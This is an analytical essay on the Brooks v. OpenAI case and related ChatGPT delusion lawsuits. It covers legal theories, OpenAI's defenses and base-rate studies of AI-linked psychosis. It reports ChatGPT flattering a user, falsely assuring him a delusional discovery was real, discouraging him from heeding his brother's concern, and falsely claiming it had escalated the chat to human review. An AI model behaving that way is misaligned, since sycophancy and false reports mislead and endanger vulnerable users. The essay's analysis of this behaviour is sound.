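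Brooks's complaint fits the Garcia approach when it objects to the memory feature or the missing cut-off, but less well when it objects to particular sentences ChatGPT wrote. His case would not necessarily end if the court decided that ChatGPT is not a product, because negligence can apply to services too. In California's coordinated litigation over social media, a judge held that the platforms were not products but let a negligence claim proceed.

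Under one of California's two tests for defective design, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Brooks's best evidence is probably ChatGPT's assurance on May 13 that it was not stuck in a role-playing loop. OpenAI could answer that users know chatbots make mistakes, but few people would expect one to keep saying a false discovery was real after more than 50 requests for a reality check.

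The other test is whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, so it matters whether OpenAI had a safer alternative. The complaint points out that ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. This is a poor comparison, since it is much easier to recognize a request for a whole book than to tell a delusion from an unusual idea. The classifiers Adler used are a better example of an alternative, although their false-alarm rate is unknown.

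It is also hard to tell which design choice produced a given answer. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that developers don't know precisely why a generative model chooses some words over others. The complaint partly addresses this by quoting what OpenAI admitted about the reward signal in its April 2025 update. But OpenAI had withdrawn that update before Brooks's conversation began, so his lawyers need evidence about the version he used. They might get it in discovery, when each side has to hand over documents.

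The standard in the complaint is "a substantial factor," so Brooks doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause of his breakdown. But he has to connect the harm to the defect, not just to the chatbot. If he would have become just as convinced and written to the same agencies after spending the same three weeks with a less flattering model, the flattery did not cause his losses.

The transcript helps Brooks show causation because it preserves the order of events. On May 19 he told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. It replied, "You're not manic. You're not delusional," and explained why his brother could not see what he saw. This is stronger evidence of causation than general praise, because his brother's concern could have led him to question his beliefs and ChatGPT argued against it. OpenAI could point to his cannabis use, his leading prompts and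 the encouragement Gemini gave him at one stage.

Causation is harder to show for the missing warnings. According to the complaint, adequate warnings would have introduced "necessary skepticism." But Brooks was already skeptical and kept taking his doubts to ChatGPT, so a notice that chatbots can be wrong might have changed little. A warning that ChatGPT could not reliably check its own claims would have been more useful to him.

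The weakest part of the complaint is its account of Brooks's losses. It alleges that he spent more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, that his work suffered, that he withdrew from his family, and that he suffered financial, reputational and emotional harm. But the paragraph connecting the design defects to his losses refers to "her job and apartment," and the closing request is for judgment in favor of "Allan Madden." Hannah Madden is another of the seven plaintiffs, so the lawyers appear to have copied passages from her complaint. They can correct the mistake, but Brooks will need a proper account of his own losses.

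### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI has set out its defenses most fully in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The suit makes similar product, negligence and unfair-competition claims and adds wrongful death. In November 2025 OpenAI answered that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) that, according to the company, ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

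OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to TechSpot, because its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing. He said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, 2025).

These arguments would work less well against Brooks. His complaint says he had no sign or diagnosis of mental illness before May 2025, and asking about pi doesn't break any rule. A more relevant clause in OpenAI's terms, which TechSpot also mentions, tells users not to treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of facts. OpenAI could argue that Brooks did that. He could reply that he wrote to outside experts asking them to check the work.

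According to the complaint, OpenAI's terms require arbitration and limit the company's total liability to $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater. Brooks argues that the terms are invalid because a user accepts them by clicking a large "Continue" button beneath a faint line of text, without having to open them. If a court enforced them, he might not get a jury trial.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to start with the facts and to argue its case with respect for the people involved. It also objected that the Raine complaint quoted selectively from the chats. Brooks's complaint is selective too, but he has already let reporters and Adler examine his chat history, so a dispute about context should be easier to settle in his case.

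OpenAI may have two broader defenses. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from suits over content that other people publish. That defense seems weak here, since ChatGPT wrote the sentences at issue. The First Amendment could be a bigger obstacle. In Garcia, the court let Character.AI invoke its users' right to receive speech but was not ready to hold that a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. Brooks may therefore do better by challenging the memory feature or the way OpenAI trained the model than what ChatGPT said about his theory.

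### From twelve cases to 33

In November 2025 the lawyers for Brooks and the six other plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle their cases and Raine, which California allows for similar suits from different counties. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and argued that separate courts would repeat the work and might reach conflicting rulings.

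OpenAI supported the request, while the Raine family and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a suit over a killing in Connecticut, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which covered the original eight cases and four newer ones. The order doesn't include the two plaintiffs' reasons for objecting. The Raines had sued more than two months before Brooks, and OpenAI had already answered their complaint, so they probably had more to lose from waiting.

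Murphy paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. The parties had to keep negotiating over documents already in dispute, but they could not file discovery motions or keep litigating whether the complaints were legally sufficient. The proceeding became JCCP 5431, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases." It does not merge the suits or require a joint trial. The main effect for Brooks is that a ruling on a shared question, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, could decide much of his case too.

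Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the cases. In August 2026 he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The team has four lead lawyers, one who handles communication, and a six-member steering committee. Schulman warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate.

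On December 1, 2026, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits and described the product question as central. By then, more than a year after Brooks sued, the cases appear to have had no settlement, trial date or ruling on the pleadings.

### Harm to users and to other people

The cases differ a lot in who suffered and what the plaintiffs have to prove. Jacob Irwin's case is similar to Brooks's. Irwin, 30, alleges that ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder and suicidal thoughts. His lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project list involuntary commitment among the harms to survivors in the seven suits. A hospital stay would leave medical records from the time of the illness, whereas no clinician whose views are public examined Brooks during his episode.

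First County Bank's suit, brought for the estate of Suzanne Adams, concerns a killing by a ChatGPT user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed Adams, his mother, and then himself. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. It is suing both OpenAI and Microsoft. Adams was not the user, so the estate has to explain why OpenAI owed her a duty and how the chats led to Soelberg's crime.

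Soelberg's own estate brought a separate suit in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss it or pause it because of the state case. He refused in April 2026 because the state case would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

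Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI could make the same argument against Adams's estate. The argument is weaker against Brooks, who was himself the user and told ChatGPT at the time how he was doing.

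A woman who sued OpenAI anonymously in April 2026 alleges that ChatGPT fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he used it to harass her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), he had recently left a mental health facility, and she feared he would use ChatGPT again to plan threats. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on May 6. The order was an emergency measure, not a finding that OpenAI was liable. It was much easier to carry out than the changes Brooks wants, because it affected one account that OpenAI had already suspended.

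### The suits of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They share outside counsel, and long passages of their complaints are identical. They mainly accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, as Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

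Delusions are a small part of these complaints. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, but they also list help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and even poor tax advice. They focus heavily on children and the collection of their data. Sycophancy has a larger role than delusions. The states cite it, along with the models' imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. The Brooks transcript contains plenty of flattery, but it can't show the company's motive. The states would need internal records to show that, such as those on how OpenAI chose between versions of GPT-4o.

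A deception claim depends largely on what a company told the public and whether it was true. The states may therefore be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular person's delusion, which is the hardest part of Brooks's case. Florida had sued in June under its own law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, so courts in nine states could now rule differently on similar questions.

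The same day, Tech Justice Law (2026), formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, and its partners filed four more private suits in San Francisco and expect them to join JCCP 5431. One is by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. It alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, made dark statements to deepen his engagement and romanticized death.

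According to the suit, Mathias first expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, more than a month after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ordinary app. When the original plaintiffs asked for coordination, they argued that all eight cases involved the same version of the product. The Habib case appears to involve a newer version. If so, evidence about GPT-4o may not be enough, and OpenAI can't answer every suit as it answered questions about Brooks, by saying that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT.

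## The objection that anecdotes mislead

Brooks's lawyers have to explain what happened to one man, which is a separate question from whether his case is evidence about ChatGPT's other users. Several writers argue that ChatGPT has so many users that some were bound to lose touch with reality whatever it told them.

The dispute mixes up three claims: that the chatbot wrote certain things, that what it wrote caused or worsened a delusion, and that such cases are common. A full transcript shows what the chatbot wrote. It also gives some evidence about cause, because it records what Brooks believed before and after each reply, but it can't show what he would have believed without ChatGPT. It gives no evidence about how common such cases are.

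*Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* is mostly about what ChatGPT wrote and how it drew Brooks in, but it also calls him "one of a growing number of people" having such conversations, without giving figures. Hill and Freedman acknowledged that most known cases might involve ChatGPT because it has far more users than its rivals. They could have applied the same reasoning to the growth in cases, since the number of users was growing too.

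### Which critics mean the Brooks article

Most of the criticism concerns other stories. Andy Masley published his argument from user numbers in June 2025, two months before the Brooks article. Michael Halassa, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, responded to Futurism's reporting and to the Times's account of Alexander Taylor, a Florida man whom police shot dead after he came to believe that ChatGPT had killed an AI he loved. The newsletter Slow Boring covered the subject in August without mentioning Brooks.

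Four psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, came closest to criticizing the reporting directly. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) cite the Brooks article among media accounts of people who supposedly had no psychiatric disorder, and warn that a careful clinical history might have revealed risk factors such as lost sleep or cannabis use. The warning is fair for such accounts in general, but Hill and Freedman had reported both risk factors in Brooks's case.

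None of these critics objects to the reporting on the grounds that the Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which the reporters disclosed in the article. A reader did raise the suit in a comment under Grimm's *ChatGPT touts conspiracies, pretends to communicate with metaphysical entities*, an article about Hill's June 2025 story, saying the coverage felt "less like journalism and more like part of the lawsuit." The suit is a reason to check the Times's reporting, and Adler did go through the same chats. But reading the chats can't rule out that the suit influences which stories the Times pursues and how prominently it runs them.

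### Masley's numbers

Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, assumes that a billion people, one in eight worldwide, use a chatbot every week. He estimates how many people are prone to religious delusions. About 24 million people have schizophrenia and 40 million have bipolar disorder, and he cites a study that found such delusions in 25 to 39 percent of schizophrenia patients and 15 to 22 percent of those with mania or bipolar disorder. That gives 12 to 18 million people, and he uses the higher figure, or one person in 444.

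Next, Masley assumes that chatbot users are as prone to delusions as everyone else, which gives about 2.25 million delusion-prone users. Finally, he assumes that 10,000 people believe a chatbot is God, a number he bases on a headline about "tens of thousands." Since 10,000 is less than half a percent of 2.25 million, he concludes that the number is not surprising. He adds that ChatGPT's user base roughly doubled around April and May 2025, when reports of spiritual delusions surged, so the number of cases would have doubled even if the chatbot had no effect.

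Masley says these are very rough guesses. The 10,000 is the shakiest, but even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be under 5 percent of the people he counts as prone. The main weakness is in his conclusion. He shows that prone users could account for all the cases, but not that the chatbots had no effect. A person can be prone to delusions for years without having one. If a chatbot then sets off an episode, it has harmed that person, even though he was already among the 2.25 million.

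Some of Masley's other points don't fit Brooks's case. He argues that ChatGPT says crazy things only when users work hard to make it, and that anyone who does so and then believes the result is already detached from reality. Brooks's conversation went from a question about pi to that point in 36 messages. Masley also wants companies to treat him as an adult and let a chatbot play God if he asks it to. That seems reasonable, but Brooks kept asking ChatGPT whether his discovery was real, and treating Brooks as an adult would have meant answering him honestly.

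### Amplifier or cause

In *AI Psychosis? Not So Fast*, Halassa objects to the picture of the chatbot as a predator that manipulates its victims. He argues that people readily see a mind behind anything that responds coherently, and that a language model has no intention to mislead. He thinks it more plausible that chatbots amplify what is already there. A journal only records someone's strange theory, and an online forum adds approval and the occasional objection, while a chatbot will elaborate on any idea at any length. He also suspects that news coverage leads some people to adopt the role of "AI victim" because it is easier to accept than an underlying illness.

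Halassa is right that chatbots don't intend harm, but they can still do damage by amplifying delusions. Hill and Freedman did write that ChatGPT was "weaving a spell," yet their main explanation, Toner's description of chatbots as improv machines, involves no malice. Vasan, the psychiatrist who read the transcript for them, called the chatbot an accelerant that turned a "little spark" into a fire, which is close to Halassa's own view. His point about people adopting a role is a good reason to distrust recollections, but it applies less to a transcript written during the episode. Halassa also grants that some reported cases involve people with no apparent history or risk factors, and says that if the pattern holds up, it may be something unprecedented.

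Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse* is less skeptical than the first half of its title suggests. It relies on Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist who described 12 patients admitted to a hospital with severe psychotic symptoms after obsessive chatbot use. Many had other risk factors, including mental illness, drug use, pregnancy and infection. "A.I. isn't causing psychosis," Sakata said, but he thought it was speeding it up and making it more severe. He compared chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer without giving it to every smoker. But doctors say cigarettes cause lung cancer because they raise the risk, so his comparison supports the claim he was denying.

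Sakata picked the 12 because of their chatbot use, and they were a small fraction of his patients. To learn whether chatbots made them worse, he would have to compare them with similar patients who didn't use chatbots. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the San Francisco psychiatrists, told López González about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers don't cause the mania, and heavy chatbot use could also be a symptom. It could also trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or make an illness that was coming anyway start sooner or be more severe.

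The order of events sometimes helps show whether a chatbot caused a delusion. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old whose doctors had diagnosed psychosis before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have started his illness, though it may have prolonged it. Brooks's long sessions and his delusion grew together, so the order of events is little help in his case.

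### What the base rate predicts

Masley counted people who are prone to delusions, but a more useful number is how many people become psychotic for the first time in a given year. In *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues (2017) looked for everyone aged 18 to 64 who came to mental health services with a first episode of psychosis in 17 areas of Europe and Brazil. They found 2,774 people in 12.9 million person-years, where one person-year is one person followed for one year. That is 21.4 per 100,000 people a year, or about 1 in 4,700.

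Even if chatbots had no effect, this rate, rounded to 1 in 5,000, would produce 160,000 new cases a year among ChatGPT's 800 million regular users, or about 3,000 a week. Some of these people would surely have talked to ChatGPT about their delusions as they fell ill, so reporters looking for such cases would find them.

The total changes a lot with the rate. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier studies and found a somewhat higher rate.

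| Source of the rate | New cases per 100,000 people a year | Expected among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago, Spain (lowest area, 2017 study) | 6.3 | about 50,000 |
| All 17 areas, 2017 study | 21.4 | about 171,000 |
| Pooled studies, 2019 review | 26.6 | about 213,000 |
| Southeast London (highest area, 2017 study) | 61.4 | about 491,000 |

The figure of 160,000 is only a rough guide, because ChatGPT's users are not a representative sample of people in these places and the 2017 study left out people whose symptoms came from acute intoxication. The same arithmetic also gives cause for concern. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, 16,000 more people would become psychotic every year, and the increase would be very hard to notice because the rate in one city can be ten times the rate in another.

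OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate supports neither side. It isn't comparable with the 160,000, which counts people who fall ill for the first time in a year, because it covers anyone whose messages show possible signs in one week, including people who have been ill for decades. On Masley's figures, 0.8 percent of the world's population has schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. At that rate, 6.4 million ChatGPT users would have one of these conditions. If 9 percent of them showed signs in a given week, they would account for the whole estimate without ChatGPT having made anyone ill.

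The estimate would look the same if ChatGPT had set off or worsened many of those episodes. OpenAI introduced the estimate by saying that mental health symptoms are "universally present in human societies," which is true, but they could still be more common or more severe among its users. To find out, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or follow the same people from before they started. OpenAI could also check whether signs of psychosis became more common among people who received a more flattering version of GPT-4o.

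### Attempts to do better

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is by surveying his readers for *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He asked them to take the survey without telling them the subject, so that people with a story to tell wouldn't be more likely to answer. The main question was whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Alexander assumed that this came to 150 people for each of the 4,156 respondents, or 623,400 in all. The readers reported 77 cases, about 1 in 8,000, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year.

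To check the method, he asked how many people in the same circle were identical twins or were named Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates. This is a clever test, but people don't usually hide their names, while a friend may never hear about a delusion or the drug use that preceded it.

Alexander could classify 66 of the readers' descriptions. Six people didn't seem psychotic. Of the other 60, 19 had a psychotic illness before they used AI, 19 had major risk factors, and 16 had picked up odd ideas but were otherwise mostly normal. Only six had no known risk factors and seemed fully psychotic, so he put the strict rate at 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the loose one. That is about a twentieth of the ordinary rate of new psychosis. With so few cases, chance could put the true rate anywhere from about a third of his strict estimate to double it. The classification also depends on what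 a friend reports. A friend of Brooks who mentioned his cannabis use would have placed him among those with risk factors, while one who didn't might have placed him among those with odd ideas, where Alexander's examples include a "math crackpot."

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2026 review by Chung, Bernier and Hudon in JMIR Mental Health, examined 71 news articles about 36 cases, selected from the first 100 Google News results for each of several searches. The earliest article dates from September 16, 2025, so the original Brooks article is not included. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 were about a suicide and 12 about a psychiatric hospitalization. These figures count articles, so a death that ten outlets covered counts ten times. Lawsuits also drove much of the coverage.

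The review supports the complaint about the press better than any of the critics do. Only 4 of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation, and more than half gave no clear information about the person's psychiatric history. By that standard the Brooks article was unusually careful, since it reported his drug use and quoted clinicians who disagreed about him. However, research that starts from news stories reflects which cases the press chose to cover. MIT Media Lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis*, for example, describes a simulation of vulnerable users based on 18 publicly reported cases.

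Jared Moore, who had read the Brooks transcript for the Times, later studied other people's logs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Some volunteered through an online survey, others came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and journalists referred a few. Moore and colleagues also thank Brooks for helping to find participants. They used a language model to label every message for 28 traits, and in a sample its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time. They found sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, and in two the user felt they needed to alert the authorities or scientific institutions, as Brooks did.

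The pattern in Brooks's transcript was not unique to him. But the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so they can't say how common delusions are or whether ordinary conversations contain less flattery. Adler's percentages have the same limitation. Some participants had also appeared in prominent news stories, so the study is not fully independent of the coverage. The researchers claim only correlations. They also mention a different approach, in which Olsen and colleagues searched a large set of psychiatric notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That search began with people in treatment, so it would have missed Brooks during his three weeks.

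The most detailed medical evidence is the San Francisco case. Pierre and colleagues chose it because the psychosis was new, and they had the patient's records and chat logs. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, took a prescribed stimulant for attention deficit disorder and had no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and asked it to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. It warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also told her "You're not crazy" and that she was "at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, where her delusions cleared with medication.

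Three months later, she had stopped the antipsychotic and resumed the stimulant. She slept badly on a trip, and the delusions returned. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" and which had done little to encourage her. She had lost sleep and taken stimulants before both episodes, but a chatbot had strongly encouraged her only before the first. This suggests that she could become psychotic without a flattering chatbot, though GPT-4o may still have made the first episode worse. Pierre and colleagues take both possibilities seriously. *The Parallel Consultation*, a later literature review, concludes that the evidence so far can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

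### What one case can still do

Defenders of case reports point out that medicine often learns of new harms from them. In 1961 two doctors, William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in Germany, correctly warned that thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, was causing severe limb defects in babies. They based their warnings on a growing number of cases, without a large trial. Chung and colleagues write that rare or severe side effects often come to light in case reports before anyone has done a proper study.

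The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the limb defects were so rare that even a small cluster stood out, whereas thousands of ChatGPT users would become psychotic every week even without the chatbot. The fact that the delusions are about AI isn't good evidence that AI caused them either. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* notes that the content of delusions follows the surrounding culture. Brooks was 47, older than at least three-quarters of the first-episode patients in the 2017 study, but a quarter of 160,000 new cases a year is still 40,000 people. Case reports can do little more here than give a good reason to start counting cases properly.

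A transcript is better evidence of how a chatbot behaves than of how many people are affected. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had sent his conversation for human review when it had no way of doing so. OpenAI has reason to fix that however many people it happened to. The same goes for the Stanford logs, where chatbots discouraged violence in only about a sixth of the cases in which a user expressed violent thoughts. Masley's comparison with YouTube falls short because a chatbot can answer a user's questions, unlike the televisions that people have long believed were sending them messages. Pierre and colleagues, who read Ms. A's logs, concluded that the chatbot had helped to form her delusions and was not a passive object of them.

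The base-rate argument also leaves out people who never see a psychiatrist. The 2017 study counted only those who reached mental health services, and Brooks didn't see a therapist until July, when he no longer believed in the discovery. The study would not have counted him, although his work had suffered and he had sent false warnings to computer security professionals and government agencies. Nor would it have counted his friend Louis, who was drawn in along with others. In Alexander's survey, people who had merely acquired strange ideas outnumbered the newly psychotic by 16 to 6.

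Harm of this kind may be much more common than psychosis, but its base rate is unknown. Alexander has a relative who was working on his own quantum theory of evolution before he had a chatbot to help him, and some applicants to Alexander's grant program propose perpetual motion machines. Nobody counted such people before ChatGPT, so nobody can say how many more there are now.
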